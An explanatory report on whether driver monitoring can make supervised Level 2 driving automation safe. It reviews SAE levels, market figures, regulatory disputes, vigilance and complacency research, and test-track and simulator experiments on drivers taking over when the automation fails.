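# Can driver monitoring make supervised partial driving automation safe?

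## What supervised partial automation is and what is disputed

Supervised partial driving automation continuously steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible for the driving. Engineers call it Level 2. Ford sells a version as BlueCruise, Tesla sells one as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and millions of cars now have a similar system. In hands-free versions, the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. The driver has to monitor a system that nearly always works correctly and step in on the rare occasions when it doesn't. Safety researchers, regulators and carmakers disagree about whether ordinary people can do this, and about how much it matters if they can't.

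### An ordinary trip

BlueCruise on a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a good example because the National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail how it works. The board, known as the NTSB, investigates serious transport accidents for the US government. Suppose a driver has a forty-minute commute, mostly on an interstate.

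The driver drives manually on local streets, joins the interstate and switches on Ford's BlueCruise. It engages only if the lane has visible markings on both sides, the car is centred between them, and the driver is looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel. This interstate is one of Ford's "Blue Zones", which are limited-access highways with detailed maps and with lane widths and curves within set limits. An icon on the instrument panel shows that hands-free mode is on, and the driver lets go of the wheel. The car stays in the centre of its lane at the speed the driver chose. It slows behind a slower truck and speeds up again once the lane clears.

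Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system gives a warning after five seconds of looking away. The driver also has to handle whatever the car can't, and some of those limits are deliberate. Above 65 mph, for example, the cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because signs and overpasses can look like stopped cars, and braking hard for an overpass is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and may still act. If roadworks lower the limit from 55 to 45 mph without closing or narrowing a lane, the car continues at the speed the driver set, unless the driver has also switched on an optional feature that follows speed limits.

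The driver can resume control, which is called a takeover, at any moment. Hands-free operation also ends if the driver accelerates past 80 mph or the Blue Zone ends. The car then changes to a mode that requires hands on the wheel and shows a visual alert if it detects none. Sometimes the driver has to take over because the car has failed to recognise something ahead. If the car gives no warning or request to take over, the error is called a silent failure, and the takeover depends on whether the driver is looking. Most commutes involve no such failure.

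### What the levels record

The vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an engineers' association, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also uses this standard. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a person could drive). At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. From Level 2 upward it controls both, and the levels differ in who performs two other duties. One is watching the road and responding to what appears there. The other is acting as the fallback, which means coping when the system fails or reaches its operating limits (the roads, speeds and conditions its maker designed it for).

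| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, immediately, with or without a prompt |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The person in the driver's seat, when the car issues a request or has an evident fault |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car, which brings itself to a safe state if nobody takes over |

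Automation levels differ in how alert the person in the car must be. A Level 2 driver must stay awake because the system depends on their constant supervision. A Level 3 user may look away from the road but must be awake to respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 passenger can sleep, because the car can handle reaching the end of its permitted highway without their help. The level doesn't depend on whether the driver is holding the wheel. BlueCruise, for example, is Level 2 with hands on or off.

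The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to how it intends to divide the roles between person and machine. The level doesn't measure how good the system is, and SAE International explains that no test or set of tests could establish it conclusively. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the user is still nominally the fallback. Similarly, a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 when a company tests it with an employee ready to take the wheel.

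A higher level number also doesn't imply better technology. Airport shuttles that run on a closed track have been Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing can get in their way. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more sophisticated technology. Similarly, a system could drive across a city every day without help and still be Level 2, as long as its maker requires the driver to supervise it. The "Level 2" label therefore describes what the maker expects of the driver, but it isn't evidence that drivers meet that expectation.

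Level 3 systems are currently rare. BMW is discontinuing its system in the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global (2026) expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. In China, however, the first Level 3 models have begun driving in designated areas, according to the Xinhua reporter 唐 (2026) in *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*.

### How common Level 2 is

The most detailed count for the United States is *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) by PARTS, a partnership in which nine large carmakers share data with NHTSA. Of the vehicles these companies built for model year 2023, 54% had lane centering, which steers continuously to keep a car in the middle of its lane, up from under 1% for model year 2015.

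That 54% slightly overstates the share of vehicles with Level 2, since lane centering by itself is only Level 1. Only 34% of the same vehicles combined it with adaptive cruise control, which sets speed and following distance. The nine companies do not include Tesla, and the count covers only vehicles built by the end of July 2023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that rates cars for safety, gives a figure of "more than half" (IIHS, 2024), but that is the share of new models on which a buyer could get partial automation, as standard or as an option.

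More recent figures from elsewhere are higher. S&P Global (2025) put Level 2 at 40% of worldwide vehicle sales in 2024. China's industry ministry puts the 2026 share at 70% of new passenger cars, according to Gasgoo's *Combined Driving Assistance Penetration Hits 70%; Huawei Qiankun Exceeds 90%* (2026). All of these figures count cars that have the equipment. Most drivers switch partial automation on only occasionally, according to IIHS, so its share of miles driven must be lower than its share of cars.

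### Three positions

The most visible current dispute is over Tesla's system in Europe, where the company now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. This dispute includes most of the arguments in the wider one. The Netherlands approved the system first, and seven other countries had followed by October 2026, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). EU member states may vote on it on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group that opposes the approval. Reuters reporters describe Tesla's lobbying for that vote in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

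Many safety researchers hold that ordinary drivers cannot be relied on to supervise, even when the manual tells them to. They reason that the more reliable the system is, the harder it is for a person to keep paying attention, which Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) call a well-known paradox in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*. They apply it both to constant watching at Level 2 and to staying ready at Level 3. IIHS makes a similar point about boredom and a false sense of security. The concern grows when the technology is used beyond highways, and ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. Still, few of these critics think nothing would help. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues regard reliable driver monitoring as essential,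 and IIHS asks for safeguards "at a minimum".

Defenders of supervision reply that it is reliable enough if cameras catch inattention quickly and the system works only where its maker has shown that it can cope. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took this view when it approved Tesla's system. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* credits "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". Such monitoring and limits take many forms in practice, and people who accept the principle can still reject the products. The NTSB finds the monitoring that carmakers now install inadequate, so it wants NHTSA to require monitoring on every new Level 2 car. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that a US congressman had asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works.

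Tesla argues that if cars crash less often with the system on, the driver's attention is a minor matter and delaying approval causes avoidable deaths. Supervision is meant to prevent crashes, so theories about its effect on safety should be tested against crash counts. But according to The News International, a Reuters investigation found the evidence for Tesla's argument weaker than the company claims.

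These positions are more compatible than their holders tend to think. Drivers could supervise poorly and still crash less, if the car drives well enough to make up for their lapses. They could also supervise well and be no safer, if the car makes a new mistake for every human one it prevents. So evidence about drivers' attention doesn't settle whether the automation reduces crashes, or vice versa.

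### Safe compared with what?

In this dispute, "safe" nearly always means safe compared with some baseline, but people often don't say which one. At least three baselines are in use.

New cars without driver aids are becoming rare. In the PARTS data, the share of vehicles with automatic emergency braking rose from 4% in model year 2015 to 94% in model year 2023. Comparing partial automation with unaided manual driving, which is what most people picture when they hear "a human driver", therefore roughly means comparing it with driving an older car.

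A stricter comparison is with manual driving in a car that has crash avoidance features. These features, such as emergency braking, do nothing until their sensors detect danger, then warn the driver or act briefly. They don't count as driving automation, so SAE International classifies driving with or without them as Level 0. A claim that automation is safer than "manual driving" may therefore refer to driving with or without these features. Cars with Level 2 usually have crash avoidance features too, so a good safety record for those cars may be due to emergency braking. The two systems can be used separately, since BlueCruise on the Mach-E would still engage if the driver had turned emergency braking off. IIHS uses the stricter comparison, and its president, David Harkey, has called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

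Level 4 robotaxis, which now operate in limited areas, need no supervisor. Someone who compares Level 2 with them may accept that Level 2 improves on manual driving and still think it a mistake, because they want to remove the human supervisor.

The choice of comparison group can lead to different claims that are all accurate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that over the same distance, unaided drivers have ten crashes, drivers with crash avoidance features have six, Level 2 cars also have six, and driverless cars have two. Researchers usually express such comparisons as an incidence rate ratio, which is one group's rate divided by another's. The ratio for Level 2 is 0.6 against unaided drivers, so a carmaker could advertise 40% fewer crashes. It is 1 against drivers with crash avoidance features, so an insurer could reply that Level 2 adds no further benefit. It is 3 against driverless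 cars, so a robotaxi company could call Level 2 three times as dangerous.

Much of the disagreement involves different baselines like these, and the baseline can change within a single document. RDW compared test cars running Tesla's system with recent Teslas that lacked it but met European safety rules, which is close to the stricter comparison with modern manual driving. Yet RDW concludes in its explanation that the system is at least as safe as "other driver assistance systems", which is a fourth baseline. Both comparisons may be accurate, but a Dutch driver deciding whether to use the system or steer the same car by hand needs the one with the other Teslas.

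The right baseline depends on the decision. For a driver deciding whether to use the system, it is the same car on the same road, with crash avoidance features working and a person steering. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system needs the same comparison, but covering everyone the car might hit as well as its occupants. Unaided driving is relevant mainly to someone replacing an old car, though a new car without Level 2 is usually available to them too. The comparison with driverless cars is relevant to what companies should build next.

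## Why people are poor at watching reliable automation

The critics' paradox, that people supervise a better machine less well, is older than driving automation. The research behind it began in the Second World War, when Britain's airborne radar observers kept missing the blips that marked German submarines on their screens during long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. The observers had extensive training and good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

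### The clock test

In Mackworth's clock test of 1948, people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its rare double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many kinds of watching task. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, so a forty-minute commute is long enough for the full decrement to occur.

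A 10% fall is modest. For reliable automation, the rarity of signals may matter more, because people detect a smaller share of signals when they come less often. People who have practised on frequent signals keep detecting more than others after the signals become rare.

Part of the explanation is that people can miss a signal without being any less able to see it. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell a signal from background (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they respond (their criterion). In the theory, an ideal watcher responds when the evidence favours a signal by a ratio of at least

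β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the chance that any given event is a signal. If p falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, β rises about tenfold. Someone who has correctly learned that signals are rare will therefore miss more of them without being tired at all. The National Research Council chapter concludes that the decrement often is a shift of this kind, and that sensitivity itself falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as spotting faint signals among fast-moving events. For a driver, a miss costs far more than a needless touch of the brake, which should lower β again. But that only helps a driver who keeps the cost in mind after months without an incident.

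### Too little to do, or too much?

Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at watching the longer they do it. Some attribute the decline to underload, meaning the task demands so little that the mind wanders. Others attribute it to depletion, meaning sustained watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it.

Depletion explains why the decrement is worse when background events come quickly, and why people do worse when events come at irregular times, which deprives them of short rests. It also fits Mackworth's finding that breaks helped. Underload explains why people in some experiments showed little or no decrement while watching 6 to 36 sources for hours, though they still missed many signals. But when another researcher had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Later work found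 that a little extra mental demand helps, but more brings the decrement back.

Both accounts may be right about different jobs. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, distinguish active fatigue, which comes from constantly adjusting to a demanding task, from passive fatigue, which comes from monotony. They cite a study of trains that accelerate and brake by themselves under a driver's supervision. Drivers reported a lower workload but more fatigue on these trains than at the next grade of automation. The evidence for cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies find a suboptimal workload under partial automation, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

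Both accounts predict that attention will fall, but the remedy depends on which is right, since an underloaded driver needs something to do and a depleted one needs rest.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's subjects only had to notice things. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens when the person watching also has to take over when the machine fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and she used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one expected. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe it more bluntly as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

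Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but that designers' own errors can become a major source of trouble. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also still leaves the operator the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

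Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice, and at a bad time, because a takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. This problem is smaller for cars at present, since most drivers use partial automation only occasionally and get plenty of practice the rest of the time.

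Someone in control of a process has a mental picture of what is going on, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. An operator who hasn't been paying attention and suddenly has to act must do so without that picture.

Bainbridge took the vigilance research to show that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a stronger claim than the 10% fall in the clock test supports. She concluded that monitoring must be left to an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, train drivers who must press pedals to prove they are awake can learn to press them correctly while their vigilance declines, as Bosch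 and colleagues report from earlier studies.

Bainbridge called the next irony more serious. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." Drivers have an easier task, because they can see a stopped truck ahead without checking the car's calculations. But they can't tell whether the car is about to brake for it, and the longer they wait to find out, the less time they have to act.

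The remaining ironies concern training. Plants train operators to follow instructions, then rely on the operators to handle situations the instructions don't cover. The most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because operators so rarely get to practice stepping in.

Bainbridge also argued that only an automatic response can handle a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. At 70 mph a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. Drivers often do get some warning of a failure, but only if they are looking ahead.

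### Complacency in the laboratory

Bainbridge asserted that operators stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. Researchers call this automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested for this with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Each person kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while automation watched the gauges and corrected faults. The person had to catch the faults it missed. For some people the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were catching substantially fewer of the missed faults than the others.

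*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail, from a version with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The automation missed two of them at a constant 87.5% reliability and seven at a constant 56.25%. It gave no warning when it missed a fault, as a green "OK" light stayed on throughout, and the person had ten seconds to respond. After the fourth block, people with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the missed faults, while those with constant reliability continued to catch few. The constant-reliability group improved when the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but never matched the others.

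In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation caught 87.5% of faults did not differ significantly in how well they monitored it from those whose automation caught 56.25%, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. People became complacent when the automation's reliability stayed constant, but the level of reliability made no detectable difference within that range. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people watch a machine less well the more reliable it is, though it is often cited as proof of that. The subgroups were small, however, and even the better automation failed every five minutes on average, far more often than the automation in any car on sale.

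The complacency also depended on having other tasks. When people in the 1993 experiments had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In the 1992 version, the experimenters told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so neglecting the gauges was partly a sensible use of attention. This is encouraging for driver monitoring, because a Level 2 driver officially has one job, and a system that keeps phones out of drivers' hands might remove much of what competes for their attention. But it would not remove the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in people who had nothing else to do.

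Bainbridge rejected the idea of adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. A carmaker that made its automation less predictable to keep drivers alert could face the same problem. Bainbridge also cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because those with the aid still made all the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

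### Losing track of the situation

A person can look at the right place and still not understand what is happening there. The engineer Mica Endsley calls this understanding situation awareness, and it includes knowing the state of the system and what it will do next. Slides from Endsley's firm, SA Technologies, list several causes of its loss, including poor vigilance and complacency, changes in the feedback operators get, and the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and a colleague automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules, and then made it fail. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness when the design left them more control over the task.

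Later researchers asked whether this pattern gets worse as automation does more. Their hypothesis, called the lumberjack effect after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the hypothesis. In a 2014 meta-analysis, members of the group had pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation had a rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.51 with routine performance, −0.34 with performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 with situation awareness.

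These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the researchers ranked conditions only by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. The pattern was strongest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. A Level 2 car already chooses actions, since it decides how to steer and when to slow down, whereas a collision warning leaves the choice to the driver.

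### Does any of this apply outside the laboratory?

Watching Mackworth's clock is very different from driving on a motorway, and one objection is that people lose interest in laboratory tasks because the tasks are dull and nothing is at stake. The radar observers had a great deal at stake, though, and their failures in the field came before the experiments, which partly answers the objection.

A better objection is that people detect large, lasting signals more reliably than faint, brief ones, and a stopped truck is large. Practice can also help. In one experiment that the National Research Council chapter describes, people who trained on a detection task until it became automatic showed no decline in performance over time. Experienced drivers may recognise brake lights just as automatically, but they have much less practice at noticing when a car that normally slows down isn't doing so.

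*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenges the lumberjack prediction most directly. Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, although the prediction was that it would fall, and the study did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning argue elsewhere that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

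Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation, a computer system that helped crews follow procedures, never failed, but a valve in the plant did. An aid that keeps working may well help people deal with a broken valve, but a driver has to deal with a failure of the aid itself. The awareness measure covered which readings mattered but not what the readings were. The study had only eight crews per condition and no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did fit the prediction.

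The point about the valve is decisive for cars, but it only removes a piece of contrary evidence. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Most of the 18 pooled experiments used students. That may be less of a weakness here, because ordinary drivers are probably more like students than like nuclear crews, who train for emergencies and work in teams. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from the US nuclear regulator's test programme, supports using students in place of experts to find safety problems related to workload, but it doesn't settle how either group would handle a failure.

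### When a better machine causes more crashes

The paradox becomes more precise as a formula:

crash rate = f × (1 − s)

Here f is how often the automation would crash if nobody stepped in, and s is the share of those crashes that the driver prevents. The following numbers are illustrative.

| Crashes per million miles if nobody stepped in (f) | Share the driver catches (s) | Actual crashes per million miles |
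| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the automation is poor and the driver catches 99% of its failures. If engineers improve the automation so that it fails a tenth as often, the number of crashes stays the same if the driver then catches only 90% of failures, and doubles if the driver catches only 80%.

Improvement helps only if the share that drivers miss grows by a smaller factor than f falls. In the third row, f falls tenfold, but the missed share rises twentyfold, from 1% to 20%. The critics therefore have to claim that attention declines faster than the machine improves.

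The laboratory work doesn't establish that claim. In the 1992 experiment, the more reliable automation missed two faults per block, compared with seven for the less reliable one. People caught a similar share of the missed faults in both cases, so the number that went uncaught fell almost in proportion. But we can learn little from these experiments about a machine that fails once in several months, which is the case that matters for cars.

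Another reason s may fall, even if drivers stay equally attentive, is that engineers tend to fix common, obvious errors first, and those may be the ones drivers catch most easily. The remaining errors could be stranger or happen faster. Driver monitoring can't do much about that, though it may raise s by keeping drivers' eyes on the road. Limiting where the system works can lower f.

Under this formula, crashes from inattention can never exceed f. Even though the driver catches nothing in the last row of the table, the crash rate there is no higher than in the first row. The formula leaves out crashes that drivers cause by stepping in when they shouldn't, and by itself it doesn't show whether the result is safer than driving the same car by hand.

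## Experiments on drivers when the automation fails

To estimate how many of a car's failures its driver would catch, researchers put people in a simulator or on a test track, make the automation fail, and record what they do. These experiments give more direct evidence than laboratory vigilance tasks.

### Prompted and unprompted takeovers

In many of these experiments, the car detects that it is reaching its limits and asks the driver to take over, a warning that a Level 2 driver can't count on. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), people at Delft University of Technology worked on a memory task while a simulated Level 3 car drove itself at 100 km/h. The car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have reached a collision ahead. *Highly automated driving* (2025), which also used a Level 3 design, gave drivers eight seconds, with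 a visual alert and an audio prompt.

Level 2 cars issue some prompts too, such as collision warnings, but they also rely on the driver to catch what the car misses. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, call this an unprompted response. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars, and neither recognised an overturned vehicle in its path or gave a warning. One also missed an upright stationary car, and the test driver had to prevent the collisions.

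Unprompted takeovers matter most for Level 2. Results from prompted takeovers are too reassuring, because drivers learn from the prompt both that something is wrong and that the car won't deal with it.

### The Volvo test-track experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes the most informative experiments on unprompted takeovers. Volvo Cars ran them on 106 of its employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car round a rural test track at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The automation steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend about 11 seconds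 before the Volvo reached it.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself the whole way but that they should still supervise it. These drivers got no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Nobody crashed, because in this experiment the car braked by itself.

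In the other two experiments, which involved 76 people, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen participants read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility to supervise. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away too long, typically after a single glance of 3.4 seconds. Half of the trained group also got one if they took their hands off the wheel for five seconds. A researcher in the back seat, rather than an automatic system, watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders according to fixed rules.

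| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Attention | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Attention | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Attention | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Attention and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Attention and hands | Car | 15 | 5 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. With a sample this small, the true rate for such drivers could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. Chance could easily explain the differences between the rows. Among the trained drivers, nine of 30 crashed with the hands-on rule and seven of 30 without it, but groups of 30 are too small to rule out a benefit from the rule.

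The reminders improved attention. Nobody who read the manual and got reminders looked away for more than eight seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those without. All but one of the 76 drivers looked at the road continuously for the last two seconds. Of the nine people who crashed under the hands-on rule, seven were already holding the wheel 15 seconds earlier.

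### Seeing the obstacle and expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers crashed because they expected the car to act. One driver told the interviewers, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." The trained drivers had learned that it wouldn't, but watching the car drive flawlessly for half an hour seems to have influenced them more than the training.

To see how drivers used the time before the obstacle, Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers and grouped them by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle it. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before, a difference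 of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. About a third of those who crashed never had a hand on the wheel during the event, and about half never steered.

However, drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may cite trust as an explanation. Some drivers may also have looked straight at the obstacle without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they hadn't perceived the obstacle until the car in front swerved, although their eyes had been on it earlier. Still, 11 of the 16 said they had realised too late that they needed to act, which fits the idea that they were waiting for the car to act.

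An experiment with a better comparison group also supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a 2019 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which a car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed to respond, without warning the driver. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. Neither group was controlling its own speed, so the delay probably came from what the drivers expected the system to do.

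*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) offers a theory that fits these results. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to minimise its errors, so a driver who expects the car to brake will watch an obstacle grow larger for longer before anything seems wrong.

### What this means for monitoring drivers' eyes

A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't measure what the driver expects the car to do. Nearly all of these drivers would have got no warning in the final seconds under BlueCruise's five-second limit, or even under a two-second limit. Mistaken expectations therefore limit what gaze monitoring can achieve.

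Monitoring may still prevent some crashes, because a sleeping driver can't avoid one and reminders largely removed the worst inattention. The experiments don't show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the car braked by itself for the only group without them.

Drivers' gaze over a longer period may also reveal something about their expectations. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the 30 minutes before the obstacle. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary, drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, stared at it too fixedly, or responded slowly to reminders. Looking too little was the most common pattern, seen in 70% of those who crashed. A monitoring system could use such patterns to intervene well before an emergency. But the study had only 21 crashes, and both too little and too much looking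 ahead counted as warning signs, so the method needs to be tested on new drivers.

Some distractions leave drivers' eyes on the road. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had drivers in a simulator take over from the automation while holding a conversation, doing a memory task, or doing neither. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the extra task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crashed vehicles. This is mildly encouraging for gaze monitoring, because a camera would struggle to detect either distraction. The experiment provides little evidence about phone use, which also takes drivers' eyes off the road.

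Requiring hands on the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to brake. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers handled a silent lane drift more successfully under a rule that made them hold the wheel if they ignored visual reminders. Hussain and colleagues found that people reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off it. The Volvo result doesn't contradict either finding, because it covers only a stationary obstacle straight ahead.

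### Compared with driving by hand

None of the Volvo experiments had a group that drove manually, so the 28% doesn't measure how much harm the automation did. Some manual drivers would probably also have hit an obstacle that appeared three seconds ahead. The test car's emergency braking also did not intervene. In an ordinary car, it might have prevented some of the collisions with the inflatable car.

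*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reviews several simulator studies in which drivers responded later to obstacles, and swerved harder, after resuming control from automation than when driving manually throughout. But studies of whether drivers notice hazards have found no major difference between Level 2 and manual driving. In one, people pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall performance was similar, but it declined more steeply with the automation on. These findings suggest that automation delays drivers' responses more than it stops them from noticing hazards.

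Lee and colleagues measured how 48 people steered and braked in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, by day and after dark. Each drive included three situations that developed into hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and three similar ones that did not. When driving manually, most people reacted before a potential hazard became a real one, but with the automation on, they tended to wait until it had.

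Mistaken trust can't easily explain this, because the researchers had told everyone that the automation would not respond to any hazard. But they had also told them to keep it switched on as much as possible, which gave them a good reason not to take over for a pedestrian who might stop at the kerb. That instruction probably exaggerated the difference. Owners without that instruction might still hesitate if switching the system off and on again is a nuisance.

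### Showing drivers what the car sees

If drivers crash because they misjudge what the car will do, the car could show them what it is about to do. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 people in a simulator, each of whom met six silent failures in city traffic. Using a display projected onto the road view, one group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw a line along its planned path, and a third saw both. A fourth group had no display. When the automation failed, the display might show no box around a pedestrian, or a planned path running straight through one.

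Drivers did not take over in 14.5% of the automation failures, and did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard. None of the displays had a detectable direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which the displays raised drivers' awareness of the situation and higher awareness went with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, so some may have rated it low because they had just failed to react.

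Showing boxes alone raised awareness more than showing them with the planned path, perhaps because the combined display was cluttered. Showing the path increased trust, with or without the boxes. Given the Volvo results, this is worrying because a display that makes people trust the car more without helping them catch its errors could do harm.

Another approach is to keep the driver steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic on a simulated two-lane road at 50 km/h. On every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take control. Drivers reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin when they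 shared the steering.

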